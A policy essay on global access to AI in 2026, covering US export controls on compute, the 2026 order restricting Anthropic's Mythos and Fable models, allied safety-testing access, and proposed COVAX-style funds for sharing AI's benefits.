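Compute is concentrated, and the United States is willing to deny it to China. There is also good evidence that it will impose conditions on friendly countries at short notice, since the November rule took effect three days after BIS released it. Malaysia promised to comply. Operators already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days to obtain licences.

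The fear in the Paris Peace Forum memo, that a government might withhold compute to win a trade dispute or a diplomatic concession, remains a forecast. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and blacklisting against countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rules, but those threats concern chips rather than unrelated disputes. The fear is reasonable because the same tools would work for broader coercion, though this does not show that anyone intends to use them that way.

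There is little evidence so far that American export controls have caused the lack of compute in poor countries. Brookings emphasizes investment, which goes mostly to a few places, and notes that many countries in the Global South lack the resources to build their own infrastructure. Large companies' purchases have probably done more harm than the controls, by raising the price for everyone. Nobody seems to have estimated the effect of these purchases the way epidemiologists estimated the deaths from late vaccines.

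The number of licences BIS refuses would be a better test of the November rule than officials' statements about it. If BIS approves nearly every application from Singapore and Brazil within a few weeks, the rule will look as symbolic as the European vaccine mechanism. If applications wait for months while American-owned data centres nearby receive their chips, foreign buyers will have a much stronger case that the United States is putting its own companies first.

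## Access to frontier AI models and defensive tools in 2026

A developer can withdraw an AI model from its users within hours. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic, an American developer, received an order from the US Commerce Department barring all foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone that day. The government lifted the order after 18 days. Australia and many other countries had already waited much longer than that for this kind of model, because Anthropic had at first offered it to very few organisations outside the United States.

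### Staged release

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it first opened the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, to give them a head start on fixing flaws before attackers could exploit them. It named 11 outside launch partners, all of them American, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so cost probably kept few of them out.

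In a staged release like this one, a developer starts with a small group of users and adds more in steps as it learns how people use the model and might misuse it. The practice predates Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared disinformation, as Louise Marie Hurel notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI.

At the end of April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The claimed compute shortage is the closest parallel in this episode to a shortage of vaccine doses, since new users might have slowed the government's own work with the model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according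 to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

Anthropic widened the programme on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days. The scheme is voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models it covers.

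### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Project Glasswing partners. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Officials were worried about a reported weakness in Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic considered minor.

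The ban extended to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, of Queensland University of Technology, point out that a cloud company knows its users' locations but not their nationalities. Anthropic therefore shut both models down for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). American users also lost access for two weeks, so at first the order did not closely resemble vaccine nationalism.

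US organisations then regained access first. On 26 June the government let some of them use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published as the controls ended, shows that the company was still arranging with the government to restore foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

A letter seen by Reuters contains Lutnick's terms. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune,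 2026).

In its own, more specific list of commitments, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious weaknesses, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary standard for the industry. None of these commitments gave anything to the allied governments whose citizens had lost access.

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same process. In late June, at the government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". In September, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions of OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the rest of the model more widely, so this restriction was narrower than withholding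 all of Mythos 5.

### Who had access, and when

Unequal access to safety tools can mean at least three things. An organisation may be unable to use a strong model to find flaws in its own software, a national safety institute may be unable to test the model, or a government may learn too late what the model can do.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing in April. Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic said it would bring the model to British financial institutions within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

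Australia waited eight weeks for access. Its cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warned local firms in April about what such models could do but would not tell Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, whether it had sought access. Anthropic had reportedly briefed Australian agencies without giving them the model. Australian agencies and companies got access in the June expansion, according to Information Age. The Financial Times reported that the other new countries included France, Germany, Italy, India, Japan and South Korea. The Australia Today's *Australian organisations get access to Anthropic’s restricted AI model* reported that NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the rest of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, were also to get access. None of the countries named was in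 Africa or Latin America.

| Country or group | Model for finding its own flaws | Testing by a government body | Early knowledge of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | From 7 April | From April; up to 30 days before release under the June order | Direct |
| Britain | Planned for banks from late April | From April; interrupted in September | Direct |
| Australia | From 3 June | None reported | Reported briefings from April, and British test results |
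| European Union | Offered in early June, withdrawn days later | None reported | Weeks of talks before the offer |
| India, Japan and South Korea | Reportedly from June | None reported | Mainly published results |
| Most other countries | None reported | None reported | Published results |

Information Age reported that the directive had "pulled the plug" on Australia two weeks after it got access, which may overstate the loss. Australia had received Mythos Preview, whereas the order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. But Lutnick's letter also referred to "the Mythos or Fable models", which could include Mythos Preview. Even if Australia lost all access, the order accounts for at most 18 of its days without access by the end of June. The other 57 resulted from Anthropic's choice of partners and perhaps from the White House's objection to expanding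 the programme.

How much such a delay matters depends on how fast engineers can fix flaws. Suppose a power company's software contains 300 flaws that the model can find, and its engineers can fix 10 a week. If they start in April, they finish in 30 weeks. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If attackers got one at the early end of that range, about 34 weeks after the April announcement, the company would have finished four weeks earlier, but a company that started eight weeks later would still have 40 flaws open. If attackers took the full 12 months to get one, both companies would finish in time and the delay would do no harm.

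The June shutdown probably did less harm to companies that already had a list of flaws in their software, because their engineers could keep working through the list. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the slow steps are now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, since the first partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in a few weeks. The shutdown was worse for organisations that had just joined the project and had not yet scanned anything.

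Unlike a vaccine dose, a single software fix can protect many users, including those in countries left off the list. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Kinshasa benefits as soon as it installs the update. Anthropic chose its June partners partly because many of them maintain code that organisations around the world rely on. But a flaw in software that a local electricity company wrote for itself thirty years ago will remain until somebody there looks for it. Restricted access therefore leaves the largest gaps in old and unusual systems.

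Test results spread even more easily. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after the announcement. On 30 April the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used them in its own guidance, noting that the model kept improving when the testers gave it more computing power. Australia could use the findings without being able to run the test, much as vaccine companies everywhere could use the genome that Chinese scientists posted in 2020.

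According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out. British officials reportedly saw a "wider protectionist shift". AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release a few days earlier, so not every developer was withholding access.

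By 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a second model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The White House wanted American officials to review new models before the British tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". About two weeks later the administration dropped its request, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

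### Whether the June order was securitization

Hurel's RUSI commentary analyses the June order and the executive order that preceded it using securitization theory, which examines how a speaker persuades an audience that a threat justifies emergency measures. Hurel argues that Washington took the decision about who may use a frontier model out of open politics and gave it to a few security officials.

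Lutnick wrote in a private letter that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic had spent two months telling the public that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The company therefore raised the alarm first, and the government acted on it by issuing an order.

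Officials wanted to protect the United States. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the ban online with the words "American First. Always." Anthropic had described a wider set of people at risk, estimating that a major attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people. As in 2020, people could cite the danger to argue for either sharing or exclusion.

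The audience's acceptance fits worst, because the order took effect before the public knew of it and nobody had to persuade them. Anthropic obeyed under threat of prosecution while saying that the decision was wrong, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to reverse it. Other officials may have been the audience that mattered, but even they had little chance to object. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

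An export-control expert told Reuters that the measure was the first use of a 2018 power to control emerging technologies. Other specialists doubted that the power applied, because users reach these models over the internet and American export rules did not cover remote access. BIS claimed similar authority over rented chips five months later. Hurel compares this with the EU, where the AI Office can also demand access to a model, but under published articles of the AI Act.

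The order therefore fits the theory as an emergency measure but fails as an act of persuasion. RUSI's version most emphasizes that fewer people now decide, and that part is well supported. But Anthropic had been restricting access since April, before the government did, using its own criteria and list. Hurel objects to that too, because outsiders could not see or challenge how the company chose.

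### The case for restricting access

The strongest evidence for caution came from the UK's AISI, which had no stake in American export policy. In December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network that took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A real break-in would be harder, because nobody was defending the network and AISI had removed the safeguards that normally stop a model from assisting in attacks. But the institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

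Anthropic says that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group misused a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Mythos was much more capable than the models available then.

Attackers also gain from a strong model sooner than defenders do, because an intruder needs only one open flaw, while an operator has to find and fix every flaw. *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI*, published in The Strategist by an Australian defence think tank, estimates that patching could take weeks or months, especially in old systems. Releasing the model to everyone on the same day would therefore favour attackers for a while, even if every defender got it too. Giving defenders access first gives them a head start, but it only works if the first group is small enough to check, since each additional user is another account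 that a thief might take over.

Anthropic's statements gave officials a reason to doubt Fable 5. On 2 June the company wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 a week later. It had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before, and had worked on the safeguards with American and British government testers. Even so, a cautious official could reasonably have wanted more time.

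On this view, the order did little harm even if it was a mistake. Customers went without two new models for less than three weeks and could still use Anthropic's older ones. The damage would be harder to reverse if a foreign army used the model to break into a state's power grid and the state found out too late.

A less comfortable security argument for restricting access is that governments use software flaws for spying and sabotage, and a country with sole access to a strong model can find flaws that its rivals cannot fix. The Strategist asks why a government would give rivals the tool to fix them. American officials seem to have thought in these terms, since Chatham House notes that Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos against adversaries. The argument is a good reason to keep the model from Russia's army, but applying it to friendly countries would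 amount to hoarding, because the benefit would come from leaving their software unrepaired. No published evidence shows that officials applied it to friendly countries.

### What the critics say

The critics first complain that the evidence was thin. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, gives three competing explanations for the ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*: that the safeguards had a weakness, that Anthropic had shared a model with a South Korean telecoms company without permission, or that the government was continuing an older quarrel. In that quarrel, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic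 surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk".

Officials can reasonably defend secrecy towards the public by saying that they cannot publish intelligence and should not wait for proof when the danger is serious. That does not explain why they skipped a review by other agencies cleared to see the same material, or why the order had no end date.

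The order was also poorly targeted. A weakness in the safeguards would help an American criminal as much as a foreign one, yet the order barred only foreigners. These included Chinese intelligence officers but also engineers defending power and water systems in allied countries. A ban on users in a few hostile countries would have matched the threat Lutnick described much more closely, though determined spies can disguise their location.

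Allies feared the precedent more than the weakness, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch". Britain and the EU asked for exemptions. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) cites reports that the administration would not grant the British request. Froman compares American control over models with China's control over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz.

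There is no sign that the United States asked any allied government for a concession in exchange for access. Lutnick's published conditions applied only to Anthropic. But the September request is harder to defend. AISI had tested earlier models without any reported leak and had shared what it learned. The explanation that these were American companies was not a security reason. If officials feared that a foreign laboratory might leak a model, they could have set conditions for handling it. The administration's quick retreat suggests that it did not think the request was essential.

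Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allied defenders and safety institutes also leaves the United States less ready for a shared crisis, such as a financial crash that AI has helped to cause. The argument resembles the slogan that nobody was safe until everybody was safe. That slogan proved a poor prediction for vaccines but may fit software better, because companies everywhere run much of the same code, and an intruder who breaks into a foreign supplier can sometimes reach its American customers. Still, a well-defended country would suffer less than a poorly defended one, so self-interest alone may again lead to little sharing.

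Both sides may also overrate frontier models as a defence. RUSI's commentary warns that the models distract from basic precautions such as proper login checks and resistance to phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into handing over a password. A University of Surrey paper on the June events recommends that mid-sized countries keep paying for these basics. An organisation that has neglected them would gain little from a list of 300 obscure flaws. Waiting for Mythos is therefore less damaging than waiting for a vaccine, for which most people had no good substitute.

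The Surrey paper also advises governments to negotiate access guarantees with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has a memorandum with Anthropic that covers work with the country's AI Safety Institute. The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, suggests seeking similar terms from other American developers and allowing American data centres in Australia only if the country gets access to the models they run. A memorandum with Anthropic could not have kept the models running on 12 June, because the company was obeying its own government. COVAX had the same problem with the Serum Institute. An agreement with Washington would involve the government that gives the orders, though Washington could break it too.

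## Sharing AI's benefits: proposals tested against COVAX

A country that relies on an agreement with one company or government could lose access to AI if that partner changes its mind. Several groups have proposed that many countries pool money and access instead, as COVAX did with vaccine orders. This benefit sharing would give countries access to AI systems, compute or the income they produce. The proposals are still plans, so a comparison with COVAX can test only their designs.

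### What the proposals would share

The narrowest plan, ITS Rio's *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, covers only compute. ITS Rio, a Brazilian technology institute, wants governments, foundations and companies to pay into an alliance with regional hubs, where local developers could use chips and get training. It says a company in the Global South must spend $70 million on a three-month training run for a large language model. The alliance would be modelled on Gavi, which raises money in five-year cycles and asks each country to pay a growing share of its vaccine bill as it gets richer.

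Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, proposed sharing models instead in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Their "Frontier AI Collaborative", partly inspired by Gavi, would be a partnership of governments and companies. It would buy access to advanced models, or pay for new ones, and offer them to poorer countries at fair prices. They also suggested, more speculatively, that states could earn access by accepting safety rules, and that the Collaborative could use its models to fix flaws in critical infrastructure. Anthropic's Project Glasswing later supported some repairs of this kind, but the company chose the participants.

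In September 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The fund would offer shared compute for developers in low-income countries, tools for testing models, and a store of reusable models and data. That month, UN members asked Secretary-General António Guterres to suggest voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries. The UN progress page *Objective 5.9* lists that task as completed because he delivered a report.

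In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres suggested spending an initial $1 billion to $3 billion over two to four years to help the least prepared countries reach a "minimum irreducible" capacity. This means some skilled people, compute, data and models, plus a national strategy. He named $3 billion as the target at India's AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026).

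The fund still did not exist in July, when Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said that it would have to wait until at least September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). In late November, a UN committee passed a draft on AI governance over objections from the United States and the European Union, with 79 countries in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining (EconoTimes, 2026, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*). Although the vote concerned the UN's role in discussing AI, a voluntary fund would probably need money from some of the governments that objected.

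In *Financing the AI Triad* (data, algorithms and compute), a white paper from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) propose a design that any such fund could use. They looked at nine existing funds, including Gavi, for features that seemed to work. In their design, each country writes an investment plan, a board and independent experts review it, and the country receives funding for 12 months. Further payments depend on results.

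| Proposal | Money | Who would take part in decisions | What countries would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITS Rio | Multi-year pledges, bonds and rising payments by recipients | Rich and poor governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society | Compute and training through regional hubs |
| Ho and colleagues | Pooled from member states and development programmes | Governments and companies, perhaps without states likely to misuse AI | Access to advanced models, with help in using them |
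| United Nations | Voluntary gifts, $1 billion to $3 billion at first | Donors, UN bodies and others, including recipients | Skills, compute, data and models, mainly for the least prepared countries |
| Velasco and colleagues | Pledges renewed every three to five years, with a year's spending in reserve | A "parity board", with no contributor above 20% of the votes | Finance for data, algorithms and compute, suited to each country's stage |

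### How AI differs from a vaccine

Velasco and colleagues make the most direct comparison with COVAX. They report that more than 80% of Pfizer doses in the first year of the rollout went through bilateral deals with high-income countries, and they see a "parallel hazard" if large technology firms dominate an AI fund. ITS Rio compares today's AI gap with the gap in vaccine access that led to Gavi's creation in 2000. But Gavi usually buys childhood vaccines in predictable quantities, so its experience is a better guide to ordinary years than to periods when countries compete for scarce supplies.

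None of these writers rejects the comparison outright, but Velasco and colleagues call their method "analogical reasoning" and say that nobody has yet tested it on AI financing. They also list differences between AI and vaccines, such as AI's faster technological change and potential for military use. Ho and colleagues' worries about dangerous technology are probably the best argument against treating AI like vaccines.

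A chip can do only one job at a time but, unlike a vaccine dose, it can be reused. Models can be copied, so a developer that publishes one still has it, but gives up control over it and probably some sales.

A country that can copy an AI model still needs scarce chips to run it. Suppose one running copy needs eight chips and can serve 2,000 people. A country that wants to serve 10 million people can download an open-weight model for free but needs 40,000 chips, not far below the cap of roughly 50,000 that the abandoned AI Diffusion rule set for middle-tier countries. A smaller model that served 2,000 people from a single chip would need only 5,000. In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a paper addressed to the G7 governments, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues call for public funding of lighter, open models for fields such as health and education, which they expect to reduce countries' dependence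 on compute.

Sharing vaccines with neighbours slightly lowers a country's own risk, but sharing a dangerous AI model with them may raise it. Ho and colleagues warn that the most powerful systems may be useful for harm as well as good, and may spread easily. They say the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

Sharing some forms of AI is still like sharing vaccines. Repairing a software flaw protects both the donor and foreign customers, and a tool that advises farmers poses little threat. A model that can find such flaws is harder to share, because an attacker could use it too. Ho and colleagues note that protective systems will probably come from highly capable general models, so a fund could not easily share only the harmless part.

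A donor that fears misuse will prefer to run the model itself and let others use it over the internet, where it can watch for abuse and close accounts. But this also lets the donor's government cut off every foreign user, as Washington did in June 2026. The form of sharing that best protects the donor against misuse therefore gives the recipient the least secure access. This is an inference from two separate arguments. Ho and colleagues worry mainly about the spread of dangerous systems, and Bioni and colleagues about providers withdrawing access.

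Vaccines expire, while an AI model runs as well after two years as on its first day, though it falls behind newer models. That matters little for translation or reading X-rays, where the old model is still as useful as it was, but a great deal for a power company that needs to find flaws in its systems before an attacker with a newer model does.

Countries do not need a fund to get a slightly old model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported the same for cyber tasks in July. The UN's advisory body recommended its fund in September 2024, and the fund still did not exist 22 months later. Even if open-weight models lagged by a full year, anyone could by then download a better model than the fund could have bought when it was proposed.

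A scheme that buys access to frontier models therefore buys a head start of some months. That could be worth a lot to people who defend hospitals and power grids, but much less to a school system. This too is an inference, and it assumes that companies keep publishing strong models. If they stopped, or a government forbade it, recipients would keep the versions they had downloaded but slowly fall behind.

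AI models also vary more than vaccine doses in how well they work from country to country. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) cites a Gates Foundation finding that leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English and more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language. Free access to such a system would do little for a Nigerian clinic with Yoruba-speaking patients until somebody paid for Yoruba recordings to train it.

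### Money before the scramble

COVAX had almost no money in the summer of 2020, when Britain and Canada were signing vaccine contracts, and buyers are already competing for AI chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend the equivalent of Guterres's proposed $3 billion fund on capital projects every day and a half in 2026. Divided equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, the fund would give each about $33 million, less than half of ITS Rio's figure for the cost of one training run. The fund is not meant to train frontier models and could still do useful work, but it could not outbid those companies for scarce chips.

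Gavi can use bonds to spend donors' money before it arrives. Governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and investors buy bonds backed by those pledges. ITS Rio and the United Nations both suggest similar bonds for AI. If donors pledged $300 million a year for ten years, an AI fund without bonds would have $300 million after the first year. With bonds at 4% interest, it could have about $2.4 billion immediately, at a cost of nearly $600 million in interest.

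That would have been good value for vaccines in 2020, when ordering early saved lives. It is a riskier way to buy chips, because newer ones will surpass them long before the donors finish paying. The UN report recommends bonds for data centres because such centres bring long-term benefits, but the buildings and power lines will stay useful for longer than the chips.

Guterres also suggests that technology companies voluntarily give 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take between $6 trillion and $30 trillion in transactions. He cites as a precedent a charge on airline tickets for global health, which raised just over $2.5 billion in about 19 years.

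Donors are also short of money or wary. In January 2026 Guterres warned that the UN itself was at risk of "imminent financial collapse", and aid budgets are shrinking (Franczak and Abrar, *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, 2026). At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, but the United States, the richest potential donor, is suspicious of the UN's role in AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

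The 12-month reserve that Velasco and colleagues recommend is the feature best suited to COVAX's problem. With a reserve, COVAX could have signed contracts in the summer of 2020. Gavi used a reserve of this kind, an emergency fund of up to $500 million, for mpox in 2024. But somebody has to fill the reserve in a year without an emergency, when voters have little reason to care about it.

### More than one supplier

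Velasco and colleagues would also cap each compute vendor's share at 25%, which would require at least four vendors. This only partly addresses what went wrong in 2021. COVAX relied on a single company, but the Indian government stopped its shipments, and could have stopped shipments from four Indian companies just as easily.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are separate vendors, but all three are subject to US government orders and buy many of their chips from Nvidia. A fund could meet the cap by buying from them and one other American company, then lose access to all four through a single US order. Limiting the share from any one country would be closer to the lesson of India's export halt, though this is an inference from the vaccine case. That limit would be hard to meet because the United States controls most of the world's AI compute. Bioni and colleagues also ask for "diversified supply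 chains" but do not name a second source.

A second source of models already exists, since several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. A fund could offer these alongside American models. American donors might refuse to pay for the Chinese models, but free models would need little of their money. Recipients would still need chips to run any of them.

### Promises that hold in an emergency

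The pledges and reserves that Velasco and colleagues propose would make a fund's income more reliable. But in April 2021 COVAX already had a contract with the Serum Institute and still got no doses, so any guarantee of access has to bind the government that controls the exports. The UN's financing options are voluntary even for donors.

Bioni and colleagues come closest to such a guarantee. They want the G7 to establish "enforceable guarantees" of access to compute, data, models and platforms, with binding access rights and continuity clauses, which would presumably keep a service running during a dispute. The United States belongs to the G7, so the guarantee could in principle bind the government that issued the June order. But Bioni and colleagues do not say who would enforce it or what the penalty would be, and a government that believed its security was at stake would probably break a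 promise that carried no penalty. The Pandemic Agreement's 20% share of production has the same weakness, since a government could stop the products at its border.

That share suggests another way to fund access. If the largest AI companies had to pay 1% of their capital spending into a fund for poorer countries, the fund's income would grow with that spending instead of staying fixed. On the 2026 plans of the four big American companies, it would come to about $7 billion, more than twice the UN's target. Applying the vaccine formula to AI is an inference, and the companies would no doubt resist it.

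Possessing AI technology may protect a country better than any promise of access. Ho and colleagues mention the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for countries that lose their normal supply, as an example of an institution that holds powerful technology. An AI version, which they do not propose, could keep chips and copies of models in several neutral countries for use when a provider cuts off access. The reserve would need American tolerance, because Washington now claims authority over some uses of chips already abroad. A published model on a country's own machines is much harder to take away than access to such a reserve.

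### Votes for recipients

Gavi's board has seats for governments that receive its vaccines, alongside donors, companies and others. African countries still had to wait for vaccines in 2021 because manufacturers and exporting governments made the most important decisions. A vote inside a fund lets recipients influence how it distributes what it already has. It might also get them better information. Strive Masiyiwa complained that COVAX had hidden from African governments that pledges had not been paid.

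Velasco and colleagues blame some of COVAX's shortfalls on company influence. They say drug companies' seats on Gavi's board kept prices secret, and they cite the bilateral Pfizer deals as an example of "capture by profit-seeking actors". But rich countries paid higher prices, which gave Pfizer a reason to serve them first, whoever sat on the board. Better voting rules would have done little to change that incentive.

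The 20% limit on a contributor's votes also gives recipients less power than it seems to, because five donors with 20% each would hold every vote. The limit keeps one donor from dominating the others. Recipients would get their power from the parity board, which presumably has equal numbers of donors and recipients.

The Global Environment Facility, another fund in the Oxford review, requires every decision to have the support of 60% of member countries and of members who provide 60% of the money. In a fund with ten equal donors and 90 recipients, the donors would need the votes of at least 50 recipients to pass a decision, and the recipients would need at least six donors. This is much stronger protection than a seat on a committee, though a donor who keeps losing votes in a voluntary fund can stop paying.

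The UN report proposes a steering committee that includes recipients, and an advisory group designed to avoid "undue preponderance of commercial interests". The UN's newest body on AI access is less encouraging. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the AI for Good Global Commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. The commission is meant to expand access and build trust, and it does not run the proposed fund. At the same summit, Baerbock was asked how the UN could give the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table", and conceded that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

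### Means to use what arrives

Money for delivering COVAX's doses came after the first doses had arrived. The AI plans include skills and infrastructure from the start, which is their biggest improvement on COVAX. The gaps they need to fill are large. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to the United Nations. About 27% of people in these countries were online, and Africa, with 17% of the world's people, had less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity. Velasco and colleagues advise building electricity supply before or alongside data centres, because most poorer countries cannot power large ones reliably.

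Vaccine doses ran short first, and delivery became the main problem later. With AI, the poorest countries seem to face these problems in the opposite order. They can already download capable models, but lack the power, internet connections, trained people and local data to make much use of them. Badr Jafar, an envoy of the United Arab Emirates for business and philanthropy, told a meeting in New York, "An AI model can cross a border in seconds. Trust, skills and institutions cannot." According to the white paper he was presenting, these institutions take a decade to build, while most grants last one to three years. The rapid, time-limited fund that the UN plans could also end before they are built.

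Ho and colleagues doubt that their own proposal would be the best use of development money, because the obstacles are much more fundamental than a lack of access. Velasco and colleagues add that spending on AI can take money from health and schools, and that a country that waits may get the same technology more cheaply. By contrast, waiting for cheaper vaccines would not have been sensible in early 2021, when each month of delay led to more deaths.

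Waiting has risks too. Velasco and colleagues cite economists who fear that AI could permanently worsen the terms on which poor countries trade, for example by replacing the cheap factory labour that earlier exporters relied on. A fund that bought servers might not prevent this. A country without steady electricity might do best to spend its first grant on the power supply, which its clinics and factories could use even if the AI plans failed.
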